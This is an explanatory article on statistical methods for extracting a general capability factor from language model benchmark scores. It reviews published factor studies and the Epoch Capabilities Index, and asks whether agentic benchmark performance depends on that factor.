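# The general capability factor in language model benchmarks and whether agentic performance depends on it

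## What a general factor is and how it is extracted from benchmark scores

Developers and outside testers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others, even when the subject matter has little in common. The general factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of this shared variation. The idea and most of the mathematics come from psychology, where researchers found the same pattern in children's school marks more than a century ago.

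Some benchmarks are agentic, meaning that a model takes many actions with tools or in an environment before anyone scores the result. Researchers disagree about how much success on these benchmarks depends on the general factor. They disagree partly about the data and partly about what the extraction procedure can detect. The procedure is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The table of scores

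Every analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compiled such a table for 77 publicly available models from 21 families. One column held scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in which a model's answer to one question does not affect the next question.

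Ruan and colleagues tried to predict scores on AgentBench, an agentic benchmark, from their table. In an agentic task, a model might receive a command line and a goal. It issues a command, reads the output and issues another, continuing for many turns. Its score depends on the final result, and an early mistake can ruin every later step. The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs the test.

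Both kinds of test produce a numerical score, and the calculation treats these scores the same way. Some tables have one row per model, while others have a separate row for each model configuration (one model under one reasoning or effort setting). Extra rows for near-copies of the same model add little information.

### The positive manifold and Spearman's inference

The next step is to compute the correlation between every pair of columns. For language models, these correlations are mostly positive. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found correlations ranging from 0.11 to 0.93 among 19 reasoning subtests across 4,395 models. When every pair of tests correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

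In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman published one of the first such correlation tables. It covered six measures of the boys at a preparatory school: classics, French, English, mathematics, the ability to tell musical tones apart, and musical talent. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between telling tones apart and musical talent to 0.83 between classics and French.

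What struck Spearman was the order in the table. Classics had the highest correlations with everything else, French came next, and the ranking stayed almost the same whichever column he read down. A single common cause would produce exactly this. Suppose that each test has a loading on one factor, a number that states how strongly its score is tied to that factor, and that the tests share nothing else. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. It follows that for any four tests, numbered 1 to 4, three products must be equal:

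r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

For Spearman's four school subjects, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are nearly equal. He later turned the equal-products condition into a formal test.

In 1904 Spearman used a different calculation. He took two groups of tests and divided the average correlation between the groups by the geometric mean of the average correlations within them. The result estimates how closely the common element of one group matches that of the other, with measurement error removed. He tried this on twelve randomly chosen pairs of groups and got an average of 1.00. He concluded that different branches of intellectual activity are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in parentheses show that he allowed for more than one cause, and he postponed the question of what the function was. Later critics showed that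 a positive manifold, in which all the tests correlate positively, can also arise without a single common cause.

He also reported an exception. When the two groups were very narrow, Latin translation with Latin grammar on one side and French prose with French dictation on the other, the calculation gave

0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86

The square of 0.86 is about 0.74, so the two Latin tests shared 74% of their common element with the French tests, and the other 26% was specific to Latin. Even in the paper that introduced the general factor, the results showed a real group of skills alongside a strong general factor.

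### Principal component analysis

Most studies of language models extract the factor by principal component analysis (PCA). The analyst first rescales each benchmark's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores do not dominate the result. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the rescaled scores with the largest variance, subject to the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, or PC-1. PC-2 is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with PC-1, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks.

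The weights for each component are an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and the component's variance is the corresponding eigenvalue. Each of the n tests contributes a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n, and a component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by n. A test's loading on a component is the correlation between the two, and it equals the test's weight times the square root of the component's eigenvalue.

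In Ruan and colleagues' 2024 table of benchmark scores, PC-1 explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together explained about 97%. PC-1 was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. PC-2 emphasized mathematics and coding, and PC-3 mainly emphasized programming. A year later, Kearns found a similarly dominant first component on different tests. When he repeated the analysis, leaving out one subtest each time, the first component always explained at least 73% of the variance.

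How impressed should anyone be by 80%? An artificial case helps here. Suppose n tests all correlate with each other at the same value r. Every row of the correlation matrix then contains a single 1 and n − 1 copies of r, and PC-1 is the plain sum of the tests with equal weights. Its eigenvalue is the row total:

first eigenvalue = 1 + (n − 1)r

If every pair of four tests correlates at r = 0.73, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 3 × 0.73 = 3.19, which is 80% of the total variance of 4. The other three eigenvalues are 0.27 each. In this case the tests share only one common factor.

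If four tests form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.79 within each pair and 0.68 between tests from different pairs, each row of the correlation matrix adds up to 1 + 0.79 + 2 × 0.68 = 3.15. PC-2 is one pair's scores minus the other's, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.79 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.43.

| Eigenvalue | Every correlation 0.73 | Two pairs: 0.79 within, 0.68 between |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.19 (80%) | 3.15 (79%) |
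| Second | 0.27 (7%) | 0.43 (11%) |
| Third | 0.27 (7%) | 0.21 (5%) |
| Fourth | 0.27 (7%) | 0.21 (5%) |

These situations look the same from the first line alone. The first eigenvalue of the paired tests depends only on their average correlation, which is 0.717. If all six correlations were 0.717, the first eigenvalue would still be 3.15, but the tests would no longer form pairs. A dominant first component shows that the average correlation is high, but not whether the tests also fall into groups.

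The pairs are also easy to detect in the data. Spearman's product condition fails badly, since 0.79 × 0.79 is 0.62 while 0.68 × 0.68 is 0.46. His calculation for the common elements gives 0.68/0.79 = 0.86, the same figure as for Latin and French. The evidence for groups is in the pattern of the correlations, which the size of PC-1 barely reflects.

### Common factors and rotation

PCA has a second limitation, which is that it works on total variance. Some of the variation in any benchmark is peculiar to that benchmark: an odd answer format, a prompt that trips up certain models, wrong answers in the key. PCA has nowhere to put this variation except in the components. Common-factor analysis gives it a place of its own. Kearns writes the model as

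x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f its position on a few common factors, L the table of loadings, and e an error term with a separate variance for each benchmark. PCA, read as a model of common causes, amounts to the same equation with e set to zero.

When factors are uncorrelated, a test's squared loadings add up to its communality, the share of its variance that the common factors explain. The rest is its uniqueness. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) fitted a factor model to the scores of 60 language models on 44 tasks. They used principal axis factoring, which chooses loadings to reproduce the correlations between tests and excludes the variance specific to each test. MMLU had the highest uniqueness in their eight-factor solution, 0.38, so more than a third of the variance in MMLU scores was specific to MMLU.

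In the artificial case where all correlations equal r, PC-1 accounts for r + (1 − r)/n of the variance in n tests, while the common factor accounts for r. For the four tests correlated at 0.73, PC-1 accounts for 80% and the common factor for 73%. The gap shrinks as the number of tests grows, so the choice of method matters most for tables with few tests.

Maimon and colleagues argue that it matters for large ones too. They repeated their analysis with PCA and found that the two methods ranked models rather differently, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.73 between corresponding scores. As an outside check, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The average of their eight factor scores correlated with the Arena ratings at 0.73, and the PCA average at only 0.28. This favors common factors, but the comparison covered just 13 models, and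 a simple average of the raw task scores did better than both, at about 0.86.

With two or more factors, the loadings are not unique, because an analyst can rotate the factors without changing how well they reproduce the correlations. This is like turning the axes on a map, which changes the coordinates of the points but not the distances between them. A common choice is varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and rotates them until each test loads strongly on only a few. Oblique methods let the factors correlate. A loading is then a regression weight rather than a correlation, which is why published loadings sometimes exceed 1.

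Rotation changes the loadings of the two pairs of tests. Before rotation, all four tests load at 0.86 on the first factor, which accounts for 73.5% of the total variance. The second factor accounts for 5.5% and separates the pairs, with loadings of 0.23 for one and −0.23 for the other. After varimax rotation, each pair loads at 0.77 on its own factor and at 0.44 on the other, and each factor accounts for 39.5% of the total variance. An oblique rotation gives each pair its own factor, with loadings of 0.89, and the two factors correlate at 0.86.

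These three descriptions all fit the same six correlations perfectly, so one author could correctly report a dominant general factor and another could correctly report two skills of equal weight. Neither a large unrotated first factor nor a list of separate skills obtained after rotation, such as the eight that Maimon and colleagues name, is therefore evidence against the other description.

One way to represent both is to model the two correlated factors as depending on a more general factor. The general factor then explains 68% of each test's variance, while 11% is shared only within the test's pair and 21% is unique to the test. PC-1 seemed to explain more, at 79%, because it also included some of the other variance.

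### Item response theory

Factor analysis draws straight lines between ability and score, and benchmark scores cannot follow a straight line for ever. They stop at 100%, and on multiple-choice tests they level off at the rate of lucky guesses. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for individual test questions, replaces the line with an S-shaped curve. In its three-parameter form the probability of a correct answer is

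p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test, and c is its chance of guessing right. The difficulty b is the ability at which the probability of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1, and the discrimination a sets how steep the curve is at that point. For example, suppose a question has five options, so that c = 0.2, and that a = 1 and b = 0. A model then answers correctly about 30% of the time if θ = −2, 60% if θ = 0, and about 90% if θ = 2. Kearns applied the same curve to the score on a whole subtest, with the simplifying assumption that all its questions are equally hard.

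The discrimination is roughly analogous to a loading in factor analysis. The curve matters most at the ends, where nearly all models pass a benchmark or nearly all fail it. Scores there bunch together, which lowers the benchmark's correlations with other tests, whatever ability it draws on. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks at once, uses a curve of this family. However, a statistical model with a single θ assumes one dimension, so it cannot show by itself that there is only one.

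### How many factors to keep

PCA returns as many components as there are tests, so the analyst has to decide which to keep. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) traces the three best-known rules for deciding this to Kaiser in 1960, Horn in 1965 and Cattell in 1966.

Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component with less variance than a single test hardly summarises anything. But in a finite sample, even columns of pure noise correlate slightly by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1 when there is no underlying factor. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* gives this as the reason the rule regularly keeps too many factors.

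In Cattell's scree test, the analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order, judges by eye where the steep drop levels off (the "elbow"), and keeps the factors before that point.

Horn's parallel analysis keeps only the factors that are larger than those found in random data of the same shape. The analyst generates, for example, 100 tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one and computes the eigenvalues of each. A variant shuffles each column of the real table separately, which destroys the correlations but keeps each column's values. The analyst then compares the real eigenvalues with the random ones of the same rank, starting with the largest, and stops counting factors when a real eigenvalue doesn't exceed the random threshold. Horn used the average of the random eigenvalues at each rank as the threshold, but many analysts now use the 95th percentile, which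 is stricter.

Simulations mostly favour Horn's parallel analysis. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* describes a test on artificial data with four true factors and a sample of 200. Kaiser's rule gave too many factors when combined with PCA. The scree test usually gave four but varied a lot between data sets, and parallel analysis came very close to four. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites a 1986 comparison of five methods that found parallel analysis consistently accurate. About 65% of its errors were overestimates.

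The rules for choosing the number of factors can disagree on real data. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes a software package for analysing questionnaires, analyses a set of 50 items. Parallel analysis indicated five factors, Kaiser's rule indicated six, and another index indicated two. The scree plot had no sharp elbow.

In language model studies, the numbers of tests and models strongly affect how large an eigenvalue noise alone can produce. With n tests and m models, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise is about (1 + √(n/m))². For the 19 subtests and 4,395 models that Kearns analysed, this is 1.14, hardly above Kaiser's threshold of 1. His first eigenvalue was 11.70, and parallel analysis still supported keeping five factors. For the 44 tasks and 60 models of Maimon and colleagues, the noise eigenvalue is about 3.4. They chose eight factors using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that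 the factors cover 85% of the variance, but with so few models per task, a threshold of 1 lets in a good deal of noise. The eight factors hardly changed when they dropped 30% of the models at random. Even so, the stability of the overall pattern is better supported than the exact number of factors.

A rule can also miss a real group. In the example with two pairs, the second eigenvalue is 0.43, so Kaiser's rule keeps one factor. Parallel analysis does too, since random data would give a second eigenvalue close to 1. If each group had ten tests instead of two, with the correlations still at 0.79 and 0.68, the second eigenvalue would rise to 1 + 9 × 0.79 − 10 × 0.68 = 1.31, even though its share of the variance would fall from 11% to under 7%. Kaiser's rule would then keep two factors, and so would parallel analysis on several thousand models. On 60 models, parallel analysis would keep only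 one, because random data would give a second eigenvalue larger than 1.31. The number of factors kept therefore depends on the number of tests and models, even when the underlying skills are the same. A table with two or three agentic benchmarks among many others is poorly suited to revealing an agentic factor, if there is one.

### Three questions about agentic benchmarks

"Does agentic performance depend on general capability?" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence for one does not settle the others.

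The first question is whether agentic benchmarks load on the general factor. If every correlation in a table is positive, every loading on PC-1 must, as a matter of algebra, be positive too. A positive loading is therefore not informative by itself, but its size compared with the loadings of the other tests is.

Agentic benchmarks form an additional factor if they correlate with one another more than their loadings on the general factor predict. They can do so even if those loadings are high. We can tell only from the pattern of correlations, and only if the table includes enough agentic benchmarks for the pattern to appear.

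The last practical question is whether general scores predict agentic scores for a new model that was not used in the fitting. The answer depends on the residual, the difference between a model's actual score and the score predicted from its general capability. We can also ask whether general scores predict a new model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

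The two pairs of tests show how much the answers to these questions can differ. Suppose one pair is question-answering and the other is agentic. The agentic tests load at 0.89 on PC-1, the same as the question-answering tests, so the answer to the first question is clearly yes. The answer to the second is also yes, because what the agentic tests share correlates at 0.86, rather than 1, with what the question-answering tests share. The best prediction of an agentic score from the two question-answering scores accounts for 52% of its variance. The typical error is then 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is enough to put many pairs of models in the wrong order. Adding more question-answering tests of the same kind could raise the variance accounted for to at most 0.68²/0.79, or 59%. The other agentic test alone accounts for 62%.

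Even the 52% figure depends on new models varying as widely in ability as the old ones did. Current leading models vary much less, so the correlation among them is lower, an effect known as range restriction.

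## Factor studies of question-answering benchmarks

Between 2023 and 2026, factor analyses of question-answering benchmarks reported between one and eight factors. In most of these tests, a model reads a prompt and gives one answer. Even so, several of the tables analyzed share a large first dimension. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team chose its models and tests, and from when it stopped extracting factors.

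### Early results, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, David Ilić reported a single factor that, according to Ruan and colleagues, explained 85% of the variation in scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard and the older GLUE leaderboard for language understanding.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) argued that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of language tests. They chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which balances how well a solution fits against how complex it is. This gave three factors, which they named comprehension (summarising news, answering questions about a passage), reasoning (mathematics, pattern matching) and language modelling (how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text). The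 three factors explained 82% of the variance.

Burnell and colleagues let the factors correlate. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22. Across all the tasks the average correlation was 0.56, which guarantees a sizeable general dimension. The first eigenvalue of a correlation matrix is never smaller than 1 + (n − 1) times the average correlation, so PC-1 in this table must explain at least

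(1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 = 58%

of the variance. The three-factor result is therefore compatible with a strong general factor.

The three-factor model fit the data poorly. Its comparative fit index, a standard measure of how well a factor model reproduces the correlations, was 0.70, and analysts usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that handles small samples better. Most tasks stayed in the same groups.

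Better evidence for separate factors comes from instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), which is hard to explain with a single factor. But only eight of the 29 models were instruction-tuned, and five of those were versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT.

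For the 2024 journal version of *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to match four categories from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. The scores showed a positive manifold and a strong general factor. Beneath it they identified one smaller factor, which combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. Models with more parameters scored higher on both factors, with diminishing returns.

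Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% as the usual figure for human test batteries. They leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement.

Ruan and colleagues used eight benchmarks and 77 base models, meaning models without instruction tuning. They interpreted the first three principal components as general, reasoning and programming capability. Within each model family, the first component (PC-1) rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9), and the smaller components generally did too.

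Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, would keep at most two of the three. PC-2 and PC-3 together explain about 17% of the variance, which is about 1.4 units for eight equally weighted tests, so they cannot both have eigenvalues above 1. But Ruan and colleagues wanted a compact set of predictors, which they went on to use for agentic scores, and a component too small to pass this rule can still be useful for prediction.

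### Eight factors or one

Two recent studies both used principal axis factoring but reached opposite extremes in the number of factors they kept. Maimon and colleagues analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, which they named general language understanding, fine-grained entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), long-document comprehension, truthful instruction following, specialist question answering, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

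Some of these factors are well supported. Eight document-reading and summarisation tasks load on the long-document factor at 0.79 to 0.88. Others are weak. The highest positive loading is 0.33 on the truthful instruction following factor and 0.38 on the social and ethical judgement factor. These factors therefore explain about 11% and 14% of the variance in the tests with those loadings, so it is hard to see either as a skill on a par with reading long documents.

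Maimon and colleagues justify their choice of eight factors by repeating the analysis with fewer and with more. With six or seven factors, some of the skills merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant while the original eight shifted only moderately. Eight is therefore a reasonable number of factors for their table, but this result is not evidence against a general factor.

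Maimon and colleagues also fitted the factor model to 48 older language models and used it to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The error was three to four times as large for the newer models (0.32 to 0.42, against 0.10 for the older ones). They attribute most of the increase to a few models and regard the structure as largely stable. Still, factors fitted to one generation of models clearly lose accuracy on the next.

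*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using scores from the testing organisation Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded highly on it, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

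Two of the ten benchmarks are agentic. Terminal-Bench, where a model works at a command line, had a loading of 0.83 on the general factor, and τ-Bench, where it uses tools while talking to a simulated customer, had a loading of 0.82. Both loadings are slightly below the average of 0.86 and about level with that of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. If the general factor were the only link between the two agentic tests, their correlation would be 0.83 × 0.82 = 0.68. Two tests are too few to establish a separate agentic factor.

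### The fall of G

Krakauer's G is PC-1. Models' scores on PC-1 rise steadily with release date, but the share of variance it explains among models released at about the same time falls. His title refers to this fall, though it could give the impression that models have become less generally capable.

His table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025, but only 246 of its 546 cells contain a score. Developers stopped reporting older tests for new models, and the newer tests did not exist when the older models came out. Only 19 models have scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). For these 19, PC-1 explains 90% of the variance. Without GPQA Diamond, 22 models have complete scores.

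Krakauer then split the models by release date:

| Release period | PC-1 share, five tests | PC-1 share, four tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (7 models) | 92% (8 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 77% (7 models) | 80% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | not available | 64% (4 models) |

He attributes the decline to specialisation. In the first period, he says, developers mostly trained larger models on more data. Later their methods diverged as they added long chains of reasoning, tools and specialised training for code. He argues that general progress over time cannot explain the decline, because each period lasts only months.

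The samples are too small to establish much. In the middle period, the average correlation among the four tests was 0.73. A single correlation of 0.73 from seven models has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.96. Krakauer says the small sample makes rigorous conclusions provisional, and he treats the result from four models as descriptive only.

Range restriction could also produce the same decline without any specialisation. Models released in the same few months can still differ greatly in ability, and the earlier period included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the lowest-scoring of the 19 models. Suppose that all the tests depend equally on one factor and that they correlate at r. If the standard deviation of ability shrinks to s times its former value while everything else stays the same, the correlation becomes

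r′ = s²r / (s²r + 1 − r)

If r = 0.90, the average in the earlier period, a correlation of 0.73 requires s = 0.55, so the models would only have to be a little over half as spread out in ability as before. The average score on the five tests rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so scores are likely to be somewhat bunched near the top.

Krakauer also argues for specialisation from the correlations that remain after removing PC-1 from the scores of the 19 models. Seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative and the average of all ten was −0.24, which he reads as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But removing a component that weights all the tests about equally makes each model's leftover scores add up to roughly zero, so a model with a positive leftover on one test must have negative ones elsewhere. For n tests with equal leftover variance, the average correlation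 has to be −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. The observed average is therefore close to what would be expected without any trade-offs.

Correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59 after the removal, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. This suggests that hard problems and more routine ones form separate groups. In the smaller samples for each period, however, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13.

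### Why the counts run from one to eight

| Study | Models | Tests | Basis for the number | Factors or components | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 | 82% in all |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Categories from psychology | 1 general, 1 smaller | about 66% for the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Variance covered | 3 | nearly 80% for PC-1, about 97% in all |
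| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 | at least 85% in all |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule | 1 | 90% |

The rule for deciding how many factors to keep explains much of the difference in how many factors the studies report. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to cover 85% of the variance. The single factor of Haznitrama and colleagues covers 75%, so the same requirement would have made them keep at least one more. Parallel analysis, in contrast, tends to keep too few factors when a few tests share a very strong first factor, because it compares the second eigenvalue with random data that has no strong first factor. In Krakauer's five-test table, the first eigenvalue is 4.50 out of a total of 5, so the other four add up to only 0.50, but the second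 had to exceed 1.48 to count. The analysis could not have found a second factor whatever the pattern of the remaining correlations, so his single-factor result does not show whether smaller groups exist.

Larger tables leave more room, as Kearns's five factors from 19 subtests show.

The choice of models matters because a factor can only reflect differences within the sample. Burnell and colleagues mixed base models with instruction-tuned ones, and their language-modelling factor partly separates the two kinds. Ruan and colleagues used only base models, and Maimon and colleagues used only instruction-tuned ones, so that difference is absent from both samples. Model size also varied more in Burnell and colleagues' sample, from 0.4 to 530 billion parameters, than among Maimon and colleagues' open models, which ranged from 2 to 27 billion. A narrower spread in ability weakens the general factor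 and makes smaller differences more visible. Kearns's correction for model size addresses part of this problem.

Factor analysis tends to find more factors when a set of benchmarks includes many similar tests. Maimon and colleagues included two versions of HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several passages, and both load on the long-document factor (0.84 and 0.83). Burnell and colleagues avoided one such overlap by leaving out a second version of a question-answering task. The ten benchmarks of Haznitrama and colleagues mostly cover different subjects, so few are similar enough to form a separate factor.

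Adding a benchmark can also change which models are in the sample. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro to his five core benchmarks, the number of models with complete data fell from 19 to nine, and PC-1's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 62%. The second eigenvalue rose to 1.49, which is high enough to keep a second factor under Kaiser's rule but not under parallel analysis. Because older models have no MMLU-Pro scores, it's impossible to tell how much of the change comes from the new benchmark and how much from losing ten models.

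Near-copies of the same model make a sample look larger than it is. Parallel analysis sets its threshold by the number of rows, so if many rows are near-copies, the threshold is too low and the analysis may keep too many factors. Maimon and colleagues' 60 models come from 24 families. With 44 tests, noise alone gives a largest eigenvalue of about 3.4 for 60 independent models and about 5.5 for 24. The right value for their sample is presumably between the two, since models in a family do differ. Of the 29 models in Burnell and colleagues' table, 21 came from OpenAI, Cohere or AI21.

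In the one direct check of whether near-copies distort the results, Ilić and Gignac ran their analysis on 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, removing more near-copies each time, and got very similar results. However, they were measuring a strong general factor on 12 tests, and near-copies would more easily distort a small factor.

Saturated tests, on which the best models score close to the maximum, can lower correlations or produce a separate factor. Krakauer counts a benchmark as saturated above 90%. If most models get nearly everything right on two easy tests, the same few weak models account for most of the variation on both, and the tests correlate even when their content differs. This may explain why a test of paraphrases in news articles and a test about legal contracts load on the same factor in Maimon and colleagues' table. They suggest that the tests are grouped because both are relatively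 simple and models score highly on them.

The existence of a general dimension is much better established than any particular list of skills beneath it. Even studies that keep a similar number of factors may not have found the same ones. Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag, in which models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. In the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, however, it loaded at 0.88 on comprehension and −0.04 on reasoning. GSM8K loaded at 0.96 on reasoning in the same analysis, alongside MATH. Maimon and colleagues found GSM8K split between specialist question answering and precision, and in Krakauer's residual correlations it went with programming instead of with MATH.

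### Tasks with many steps

These analyses contain little direct evidence about how models act over many steps. Krakauer's table includes SWE-bench Verified, an agentic benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software, but only about a fifth of the models have a score on it, and none of his component analyses use it. Apart from the two agentic tests in Haznitrama and colleagues' table, the factors come almost entirely from tests that score a single response.

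Small differences on such tests can become large ones in a long task. Suppose one model gets 98% of individual steps right and another gets 99%, and a task consists of 100 independent steps with no chance to correct a mistake. The models would finish it 13% and 37% of the time, respectively. On a question-answering benchmark, their scores would be nearly the same and close to the maximum. Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, but a test that ends with the first answer doesn't measure that ability or how much a model's results depend on its harness.

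Haznitrama and colleagues built two tests that take many turns. In one, adapted from a test of spatial working memory, a model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has up to 144 guesses in the harder version. In the other, it sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. They combined the results of these tests and a set of visual and symbolic puzzles into one score, which correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks.

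That correlation comes from ten models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.97. The combined score also includes the puzzles, which each take a single answer, and the 11 benchmarks include both agentic ones. So although the result fits the idea that general capability carries over to longer tasks, it does not isolate the effect of having to act repeatedly.

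## Factor studies that include agentic benchmarks

A factor analysis can find an agentic factor only if its data include several agentic benchmarks. Epoch AI maintains such a dataset, with results from its own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, and condenses it into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

About a quarter of the benchmarks in the original version are agentic. In SWE-bench Verified, a model fixes bugs, and in GSO-Bench it makes existing programs run faster. In OSWorld and OSUniverse, it operates a computer through the screen. In TheAgentCompany, it does office work at a simulated software firm, and in the Factorio Learning Environment it builds factories in a video game.

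### Fitting the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind the ECI. Every AI model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, applied to a whole benchmark. The slope is the discrimination, and the chance of guessing correctly is set to zero, so a model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

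Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes an increase of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

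The curve also works in reverse. A model that scored 72% on ARC-AGI and never took WeirdML has an estimated capability of

145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28) / 0.21 = 149.9

and a different model that took only WeirdML and scored 59% comes out at almost exactly the same value. This is how the index compares models that have no benchmark in common.

Ho and colleagues estimated the difficulties and slopes together with the capabilities, choosing the values that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. After dropping models with three or fewer scores, they had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers 19% of the possible model and benchmark pairs. The fit determines only relative positions, since adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude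 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

Taking log-odds of the score turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = αC − αD

The ECI is a factor model with one factor. It assumes that, apart from noise, every benchmark would put the models in the same order. Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" cannot capture a model's capabilities, and say that they chose one for simplicity. Epoch's ability to compute an index is therefore no evidence that capability has a single dimension.

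The slopes measure something slightly different from loadings. According to Ho and colleagues, a benchmark's slope reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a few ECI points, and the slope is steep. A loading depends on how large the rise in scores is compared with the scatter around the curve, so an agentic benchmark could have a steep slope and still be only loosely related to general capability.

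Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These are good figures for predictions that use one capability number per model, but they are somewhat inflated because the predictions were fitted to the same scores. The fit estimated 253 numbers from 1,324 scores (179 model capabilities, 38 benchmark difficulties and 38 benchmark slopes, minus two values that fix the scale).

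SWE-bench Verified was one of the exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on it than its capability predicted, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which asks models to identify where a photograph was taken, several Claude models scored below the prediction and Gemini models scored above it. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

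Some of the scatter in agentic benchmark scores comes from differences between harnesses. Ho and colleagues left out the many special harnesses built for SWE-bench Verified, but outside sources generally don't run every model in the same harness. If those differences are haphazard, they lower an agentic benchmark's correlation with all other benchmarks, including agentic ones. But if some developers consistently use better harnesses than others, the agentic benchmarks will correlate with one another for a reason that has little to do with the models.

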